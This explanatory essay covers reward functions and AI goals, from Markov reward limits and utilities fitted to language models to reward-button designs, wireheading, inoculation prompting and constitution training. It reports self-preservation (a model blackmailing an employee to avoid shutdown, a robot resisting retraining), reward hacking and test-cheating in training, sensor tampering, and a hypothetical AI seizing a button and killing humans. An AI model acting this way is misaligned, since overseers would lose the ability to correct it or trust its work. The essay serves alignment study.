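Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. In another, the agent has to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose the trash robot visits two rooms in turn and should mop one and sweep the other, in either order. The robot's policies and their rewards are related as follows:

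1. A policy's total reward is what the robot earns in the first room plus what it earns in the second.
2. The two good policies, "mop, sweep" and "sweep, mop", together use each action once in each room.
3. The two bad policies, "mop, mop" and "sweep, sweep", do the same, so both pairs have the same combined reward.
4. If each good policy earns 10, the bad ones also average 10, so at least one of them is as good as the good ones.

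Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting some were inexpressible. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three further classes of task: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

Bowling and colleagues object that defining a goal by behavior can produce odd goals, such as one that requires the agent to experience something that can't happen. The mopping task isn't odd in this way, but the designer can express it as reward by giving the robot memory. A robot that records what it did in the last room can get a reward for doing something different in the next. So the reward hypothesis is false if reward may depend only on the present room and action, but it is much easier to defend if the designer can add whatever memory the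 goal requires.

### Two reward functions with the same best policy

Even when a reward function exists, behavior doesn't reveal which one it is. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal. As Abel and colleagues note, in 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Give each state *s* any number Φ(s), its *potential*, and let the new reward for moving from *s* to *s′* be

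r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the trash robot can either pick up litter in the lobby for a reward of 4, or enter a corridor for no reward and then clear the cafeteria for a reward of 10. Either job ends its shift. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 at the start, 20 in the corridor and 0 at the end.

| | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the lobby | 4 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
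| Enter the corridor | 0 | 0 + 18 − 2 = 16 |
| Clear the cafeteria | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| **Return from the lobby plan** | 4 | 2 |
| **Return from the cafeteria plan** | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7 |

The robot should still go to the cafeteria, even though the new function appears to reward corridors and penalize clearing the cafeteria. Both returns fall by 2, the potential of the starting point, because every later potential is added once and subtracted once. Each step spent waiting in the corridor gives 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, so waiting there forever gives a return of −20, which is worse than −10.

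An observer who sees only that the robot heads for the cafeteria can't tell these functions apart, though one seems to make the corridor an end and the other makes it a means. This is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, in which the reward function is unique up to scale, because the theorem starts from preferences over every possible lottery of histories, including histories that stop in the corridor. Nobody can infer all of those preferences from a robot's route.

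### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and made each model choose between them by answering "A" or "B". By default, their method samples about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, choosing those likely to be most informative. They asked about each sampled pair 20 times, ten in each order.

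They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ now stands for the standard normal distribution function, not a potential. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. To see whether the utilities captured more than the answers used to fit them, Mazeika and colleagues tested them on pairs they had held back.

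| | Average confidence in a choice | Held-back choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 58.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 92.0% |

The fitted utility functions predicted choices better in models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test that the study used to measure scale. The correlation was 0.76. As scale increased, cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer and fell below 1% in the largest models. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

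One test examined whether models value some outcomes as means to others. In one of 20 short scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't, and otherwise he burns out. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. This is some evidence that the models value hard work as a means, but general knowledge of which events lead to good results could produce the same fit.

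The most publicized findings were the *exchange rates*. For each group of people, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility as a function of the logarithm of the number of lives saved. If *N* American lives have utility ln *N* and *N* Japanese lives have utility ln *N* + 2.3, then ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This is roughly the rate they report for GPT-4o. They also report that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

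Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". They describe utilities as a coordinate system for whatever values an agent holds, which fits the descriptive view. They also say that utilities guide the models' decisions. This second claim needs more evidence than the first, and they offer two findings to support it. A simple readout of a large model's internal activity predicted its utilities nearly as well as the fitted utility model did. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

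### Tests of framing and order

One critic reran the released code and suspected that GPT-4o was answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. The model may have read "500 people are saved" as a piece of news and chosen the news it preferred. The critic therefore rewrote each option to state both who was saved and who died.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Alternative spelled out |
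|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the difference in size disappeared. The critic also found that the smaller GPT-4o mini valued a year of healthy life for "you" much more than one for "you" described as an AI assistant. That weakens the claim that GPT-4o is selfish, since a model may take "you" to mean a person. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, and agreed that the models have no single utility function. He added that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

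Mazeika and colleagues had checked their results against changes in language, punctuation, phrasing and answer labels, and found high correlations between the resulting utilities. Those checks don't refute the critic, because a correlation across hundreds of outcomes, from a coffee mug to an asteroid impact, can stay high even when the gap between two nationalities changes substantially.

The order of the two outcomes also affects a model's answers. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split. Utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-back choices better, which supports this interpretation. But some critics point out that in several cases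 the order affected the answer more than the outcomes did, so the underlying preferences may be weak.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested what happens when a model can decline to choose. Scores for different countries were fairly uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy appeared on a four-point scale without one. The forced ranking may be little more than tie-breaking. Or the model may have learned in training to profess neutrality, in which case the forced choice reveals preferences that the neutral answer hides. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that a fitted utility function depends on which answers the researcher allows.

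### One ordering or several

Later findings differ on how consistent the models are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found almost perfect transitivity and continuity in tests built around investment choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate a person's preferences in numbers. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates did not fit any single utility function.

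*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for inconsistency that random noise can't explain. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, and every option is equally noisy, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven open models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. When the open model GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should sacrifice, it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

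Mazeika and colleagues' model can still fit choices that show some of these failures, because it lets the utilities of some outcomes be noisier than others. It can't produce a true cycle, however, because in the model the outcome with the higher mean utility is always chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several consistent orderings. Three equally common orderings are enough to produce a cycle:

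- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Each answer comes from a consistent ranking, but the totals form a cycle. A mixture of rankings like this often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did.

If that is right, one fitted function could average several rankings into one that no single answer follows. But separate orderings don't necessarily reflect separate values. Chawla and colleagues also asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a question with a correct answer, and the best description of DeepSeek-R1 14B again needed about four orderings. For the newer Gemma 4 31B, the best description needed one ordering for the car dilemmas but about three for judging jokes.

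### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A model gives up nothing by merely naming an option, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Several models still had large biases toward options in particular positions, which Wang and colleagues removed statistically.

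These preferences affect what a model does next, so they are better evidence of something like a goal than choices between imaginary headlines. They still don't show whether a model values short tasks for their own sake.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities motivate models' behavior. For each of seven models, they fitted a ranking of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked each model for a piece of writing and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. The outcome was near the top of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. A panel of other models judged the writing, knowing the task but not the promised outcome.

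| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising a model an outcome it had ranked highly made no detectable difference to its writing. The tasks and judges could register a difference, since the models wrote better when told to and worse for a harmful cause. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the harmful outcomes were just as fictional and still changed their work.

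An agent that wanted its top-ranked outcome as a terminal goal should have tried harder to bring it about, and the model did not. This is the best available test of whether the fitted function describes a cause of the model's behavior. The function predicts very well how a model answers one kind of question. That is enough for the descriptive view, but it isn't yet a reason to say that the model wants what it ranks highest.

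### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Engineers also fit reward functions to people's choices and then train machines to maximize those functions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

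A small mistake of this kind can be disastrous. The example has three states, which we can picture as places the trash robot visits. The robot waits in a corridor, earning no reward, for an elevator that takes 98 steps to arrive on average. It spends one step in the elevator, for a reward of −1, and one step clearing the cafeteria, for a reward of 100. Then it returns to the corridor. A full trip takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.99 a step.

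Suppose the designers mistakenly give the elevator a reward of 5, compared with 100 for the cafeteria, because riding it is a good sign. The robot can also stay in the elevator.

| Plan | Average by the mistaken reward | Average by the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going to the cafeteria | (5 + 100)/100 = 1.05 | (−1 + 100)/100 = 0.99 |
| Stay in the elevator | 5 | −1 |

A robot that maximizes the mistaken reward rides the elevator forever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward. Any elevator reward above 100/99 (about 1.01) is enough to cause this. The agent that hoarded keys also turned a means into an end, but its reward function was correct, whereas the robot is maximizing a mistaken one.

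Learning rewards from people's judgments can produce a much larger mistake. Suppose people compare short clips of the robot and prefer the elevator to the corridor because they know where it leads. Their choices then reflect the *value* of each place, not just its reward. If we measure from the corridor and subtract the average of 0.99 for each step, the cafeteria's value is 100 − 0.99 = 99.01 and the elevator's is −1 + 100 − 1.98 = 97.02. A standard method treats such choices as judgments of only the reward shown in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, this method learns the values as if they were rewards, so it would give the elevator almost as much reward as the cafeteria.

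Their proof of disaster covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can reach the real goal only rarely and can easily linger at a promising step on the way. With longer clips, the learned reward would mix reward and value instead of matching value exactly, but the example shows that even a little value in the mix can be enough to cause disaster.

A potential would have avoided the problem. With no discounting and a potential of 5 in the elevator and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 5 on entering and loses 5 on leaving, so a full trip still earns 99 and each extra step in the elevator still reduces the total by 1. The mistaken reward instead gives the robot 5 for every step it stays in the elevator.

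## Designs for artificial goals

A correct reward function would have kept the robot from riding the elevator forever, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the robot want a clean cafeteria. The other agent had a correct reward function and still ran past the coin. If reward shapes goals without becoming one, designers can't install a goal by writing it down as a reward. They have to work out what an agent will want after training on a given set of tasks and prompts. The main proposals rest on different assumptions about what reward does.

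### A button that works like a drug

One option is to make reward the goal on purpose. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines an agent that learns and plans roughly as a brain does, with its reward function connected to a button on a wall. After a few presses the agent wants more of them, as a person who has tried an addictive drug wants more of the drug. The designers can then offer to press the button in return for a working app or a better solar cell. The setup goes roughly like this:

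1. The designers let the agent learn about the world, for example from videos in an isolated environment.
2. They switch off its other sources of reward, such as curiosity, or make them much weaker than the button. They can also reset its value function to zero.
3. They press the button a few times while the agent watches on a video feed. Telling it about the button isn't enough, just as reading about cocaine isn't.
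4. They always press when they have promised to, so that the agent trusts them.

The video feed matters because it lets the agent see a press just before every reward, so the learning algorithm credits the reward to that sight. Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough, just as one delicious meal can be enough to get a person to find the way back to the restaurant, book a table and work out which bus to take during road construction.

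Such an agent could do a lot of useful work. The designers might give it an account holding $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it. They would wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing, while lawyers and accountants checked whether the agent had broken the law. They wouldn't need to understand how the agent made the money.

Even here, the agent's goal is the button press, which it can see, and not quite the reward signal. If a wire runs from the button through the wall, the agent has no particular reason to break the wall open and short the wire, though it might get hooked on doing so after trying it once. Byrnes is unsure what the agent would do if it gained power. It might force people to press the button, drug them so that they wanted to, or build a robot to press it.

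Byrnes calls this a terrible plan. Once the agent could seize the button, it would, and it would probably want to kill most or all humans to keep them from interfering. Before then, the designers could ask it to invent a better way of giving AI systems goals, but they might believe a proposal that doesn't work. They could have two copies of the agent debate the proposal, but both copies would want control of the buttons and have reason to cooperate to get it.

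*Reward button alignment* also quotes a refinement from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's AI wants tokens, which are secret number sequences that it can't produce itself, and its operators hand them out one at a time. The first token gives it 99% of the utility it could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose a missed token is lost for good, an AI that cooperates has a 99% chance of getting each token, and one that rebels has a 98% chance of getting the next token and is certain to get all the later ones.

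- Cooperating is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.
- Rebelling is worth 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802.

The AI cooperates because nearly all the utility it can still gain comes from the next token. But Bostrom points out that it may not trust its operators to hand the token over. If they did so only 95% of the time, cooperating would be worth 0.95 and the AI would rebel. Byrnes considers the tokens only slightly better than a button.

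A commenter doubted that the button would produce a stable goal. People addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting them, or want an even better drug, so a clever agent might treat its craving as foreign and remove it. Byrnes replied that addicts want to stop because the drug competes with everything else they care about, whereas this agent would care about nothing else. An agent that came to want other red buttons would press them, get no reward and lose interest. This reply is good as long as the agent can learn from its mistakes, but weaker for changes that the agent can't undo, such as rewriting itself. Byrnes concedes that those are hard to predict.

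### Reward as evidence of what the designers want

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) instead describe an agent that is unsure what its utility function should be and learns about it from the reward. This resembles the "evidential" reading of reward that paul dfr described, but Everitt and Hutter show that treating reward as evidence isn't enough to prevent wireheading.

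In their example, a chess program has two candidate utility functions. Both give 0 to a neutral position. The first gives −1 to losing, and the program assigns probability 2/3 to this one being correct. The second gives +1 to losing. The program can also jam its reward sensor so that it always reads 1. If it jams the sensor and loses on purpose, it will observe a reward of 1 for losing and infer that the second function is correct. It would expect a utility of 1 from this plan, compared with 0 from staying in a neutral position, so it would choose to lose.

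Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint that compares two of the agent's own predictions about any situation *s*:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will *receive* reward r there.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the situation *deserves* reward r, given the agent's beliefs about the right utility function.

The agent may take an action only if these two are equal for every reward, in every situation the action might lead to.

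| Plan | Chance of receiving a 1 | Chance that the position deserves a 1 | Allowed? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 |
| Lose, jammed sensor | 1 | 1/3 | No | (1 if it were allowed) |

With the last plan ruled out, the program avoids losing. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the value of an action *a* reduces to

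V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where C(u) is the probability that *u* is the right utility function. The reward r no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. It can still learn from reward, but it can't plan to learn something convenient. They compare this with a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you that there is milk, but seeing milk should.

They tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states: five situations, each with four sensor settings. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always read −3 or always read 3. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent, which considered ten possible utility functions, could usually choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

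The main objection is that somebody has to supply beliefs C that match B whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter propose inferring C from a few states where the designers are sure the sensor is intact. In their experiment, each of these states gave one equation for each of the seven possible rewards, so ten utility functions required at least two states, and two well-chosen ones were enough. But the designers also had a complete list of the possible utility functions, and the agent made only one choice. It's hard to see how to impose the constraint on a neural network whose beliefs nobody can read. The constraint also removes only the motive to tamper, so an agent could still break its sensor by accident.

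### An agent that foresees what the wire would do

Both of these designs give reward a fixed place in the agent's goal. The 2018 post about heroin, from *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, instead hopes that training will produce an agent that cares about something else and turns down wireheading for the reason most people turn down heroin. It sets out three conditions:

- While the AI is learning human values, it must not be able to hack its own utility function.
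- The training must have some chance of ending with an AI that pursues what people care about.
- The AI must realize that wireheading would turn it into an AI that prefers wireheading to its present aim, which would be bad for that aim.

The post treats the last condition as the most important and the hardest to meet. It suggests training the AI among other agents in the same situation, where it could watch what happens to those that wirehead.

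For language models, the first condition has probably become the harder one to meet, because models in training often find ways to score well without doing the task, long before anyone knows what goals they have. They can easily describe what seizing the reward would do to them, since they were trained on many accounts of addiction and of machines that wirehead.

Foresight isn't enough either. The hedonistic chess agent described earlier foresaw what a new utility function would do to it, and wanted one for that reason. The post's argument only works for an agent that judges the change by its present aims. The best reply is that people seem to do this without being designed to, since they refuse heroin because they care about the jobs and families they have now. A trained agent could plausibly do the same, but the human example doesn't show how a designer could ensure it.

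### Reward as a training schedule

Turner thinks designers should stop looking for a reward function that an agent could safely maximize, because training won't produce an agent that maximizes it anyway. Designers should instead ask which habits of thought each reward strengthens during training. This differs from the usual view, which treats a reward function as a measure of how good each outcome is.

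A reward can therefore be good for training even if it doesn't describe what the designer values. The potential in the previous section gave the robot a reward of 16 for entering a corridor. Nobody values entering corridors, but the reward is a sensible way to teach the robot to reach the cafeteria. Turner cites this kind of added reward as the most prominent exception to the habit of reading reward functions as preferences.

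The order of lessons also matters, so Turner would keep the reward button away from a robot early in training. Turner compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib until the child can understand the consequences of addiction.

An obvious objection is that this advice offers no method. Designers who give up on finding a safe reward function still have to predict what a schedule will produce, and they are bad at it. For example, agents with the same training came to find yellow lines through different color channels. Turner could reply that designers who write down a perfect reward function face the same uncertainty without noticing it. Turner accepts that asking which policies would score well is useful for thinking of possible failures.

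If Turner is right, it should be possible to change what a model becomes by changing the circumstances in which it gets a reward, without changing the reward. Researchers have since done this with language models.

### Permission to cheat

Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks sometimes also misbehave in unrelated ways, such as going along with malicious requests or undermining oversight. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Developers can try to prevent it by fixing the tests so that cheating isn't rewarded, but this is expensive and they always miss something.

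Two papers from 2025 proposed a stranger remedy called *inoculation prompting*. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests," and then leave it out when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings where models learned from flawed examples. According to a summary published by Anthropic, the models picked up less of the bad behavior and still learned most of the skills. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, found that traits requested during training showed up much less once the request was gone.

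The usual explanation is that a model that cheats with permission isn't defying anyone, so reward strengthens something like "do what the prompt allows" instead of "cheat regardless of what people want." *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as cutting the link between the flawed part of the reward and how the model behaves in use. But permission can't fully explain the effect. *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* notes that telling the model "You are a malicious evil assistant" also helps, and that prompt doesn't make cheating acceptable. Such a prompt may instead make the model likely to behave worse than the training examples, so the examples no longer push it toward bad behavior.

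Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation on an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers into its code. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it eventually cheated nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then scored each model on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain influence.

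Cheating raised these scores. But when the training prompt said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models cheated and still scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Models trained with and without that prompt were rewarded for the same cheating, so the reward alone can't explain the difference between them. This is some of the best support for Turner's view of training, although it concerns the models' behavior, not their terminal goals.

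Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this attitude in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses, then ran the same training without the special prompt. The model seemed to adopt the attitude, since it spoke well of reward hacking, defended its view in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. A difference remained when they left out the one test on which the documents alone had done harm.

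Training on documents did work when it taught the model something new. Models trained on documents that connected reward hacking with particular ethical views adopted those views when they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association but do not easily override one the model already has, such as the one between cheating and being bad. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had already found that documents that only discuss reward hacking can make it more or less common.

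The most serious objection to inoculation is that it may hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally leads it to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question uses a certain format. They inoculated some models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time without a system prompt, but nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

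In reinforcement learning, unlike in this experiment, the model learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself. Harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt then had no bad effect, but the exact inoculation prompt still produced misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the trivia answers.

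Dubiński and colleagues don't recommend giving up the method, which they report Anthropic has used in training its production models. It often removes the bad behavior in ordinary use, which is valuable if developers know about the remaining risk. It is still unclear how reliable the method is, since Jose and Stastny mention another group that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

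### Training on reasons and principles

Inoculation limits what a model learns from a flawed reward, but it doesn't give the model a goal. Developers increasingly try to give models goals by explaining what they want and why. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 29, 2026 version groups its guidance under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people decide things for themselves, and show care for those their work affects. The aim is for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

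A document like OpenAI's Model Spec describes a goal but doesn't give a model that goal. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models don't fully follow the new version and that it is looking for training methods to make them do so. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

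Anthropic has published measurements of a similar approach. It trains its Claude models partly on a *constitution*, a document describing the character and values it wants them to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in invented situations where they could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared different kinds of further training for Claude Sonnet 4.

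| Further training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior without good reasons made surprisingly little difference. The result from the advice examples is more impressive, because the AI in them never faces a dilemma or takes any action itself. Just 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of advice did as well as about 85 million tokens of examples set in similar situations. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution. Without it, the rate was 19%. The advice result lends some support to Mowshowitz's complaint, since the advice concerned hard cases, though Kutasov and colleagues didn't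 compare it with advice on easy ones.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

Such a model may have learned to recite the principles without caring about them. The small model that followed written rules in an earlier section kept citing them while breaking them, and Jose and Stastny's model seemed to sincerely hold a belief that then failed to guide what it learned. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. They reply that the training improved behavior in situations very unlike the training examples, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning,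 which shouldn't happen if the model had only memorized text.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Kutasov and colleagues' later training rewarded harmless behavior, which was consistent with the principles, while Jose and Stastny's training rewarded cheating. Principles seem to last when the reward is consistent with them, but there is little evidence that they last when it isn't. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage it, and they think developers also need to make rewards consistent with the constitution. So a bad reward function still matters a great deal, even if a good one doesn't give the model a goal.

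### Protecting a mistaken goal

Suppose training goes slightly wrong and the trash robot ends up wanting trash in the bin instead of clear floors. It puts 100 pieces in the bin every night, some of which it has tipped out first. It has two ways to change, and it predicts the results of each:

- If it takes the reward wire, it will stop working and put 0 pieces in the bin.
- If it lets the engineers retrain it, it will want clear floors and put 30 pieces in the bin.

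The robot judges both options by its present goal and finds them worse than carrying on, so it turns down the wire and avoids the engineers. Both decisions depend on the foresight required in the heroin post's argument. The robot can't limit its protection to a goal that is right, because it uses that same goal to judge what is right. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, points out that an AI might seize the reward button only to stop anyone from changing its values. To an observer, this could look just like wanting reward.

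The designs differ in which changes an agent will resist. An agent with a reward button will readily switch from building apps to designing solar cells, because it built apps only to get the button pressed, but it will resist losing the button. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change, as in current-reward-function optimization, is open to correction but doesn't guard against accidental changes to that function.

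Everitt and Hutter's agent has a reason to welcome some kinds of correction. Suppose a robot assigns probability 2/3 to its engineers wanting clear floors and 1/3 to their wanting clean windows. It can do one job a night, and doing the right one is worth 1. It can ask the engineers first and then do the job they want.

| How the robot scores the plan | Don't ask, clear floors | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
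| By its present guess | 2/3 | (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 |
| By what it will have learned | 2/3 | 1 |

A robot that scores plans by its present guess avoids asking, because the answer might send it to the windows, which it currently rates at only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter warn that in the extreme case such an agent would remove its own ability to learn. Their agent instead scores plans by what it will have learned, so it has a reason to ask. But this helps only if the right answer is among the possibilities it considers. If the engineers want the robot to stay out of the laboratories, and none of the utility functions it considers reflects that, it can't learn to do so from any reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open the question of whether such agents would accept correction in general.

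Developers can also make accepting correction one of a model's values. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the new Model Spec includes a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop the model. Whether such a value leads a model to cooperate depends on its weight. If the trash robot valued accepting correction as much as 50 pieces of trash, retraining would be worth 30 + 50 = 80 to it, and it would still refuse. If it valued correction as much as 80 pieces, retraining would be worth 30 + 80 = 110, and it would agree. A robot that expected to lose more by retraining would have to value correction more, which is one reason to make cooperation a firm limit instead of one value among several.

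Kutasov and colleagues present two transcripts that show how training on ethical advice can change a model's behavior. In both, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Without the training, the model reasons that it can't serve those interests once it is gone, so it decides to use the affair as leverage. With the training, the model considers blackmail, rejects it and concludes that it should "accept legitimate oversight decisions even when they conflict with my preferences."

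This is encouraging, but the model still has to decide much of what counts as "legitimate". Before accepting the shutdown, it noted that the chief executive had approved the decision and that the security team knew. A model that learned a slightly mistaken idea of legitimacy might refuse a correction its developers were entitled to make, and it would then have a reason to protect that idea as well.
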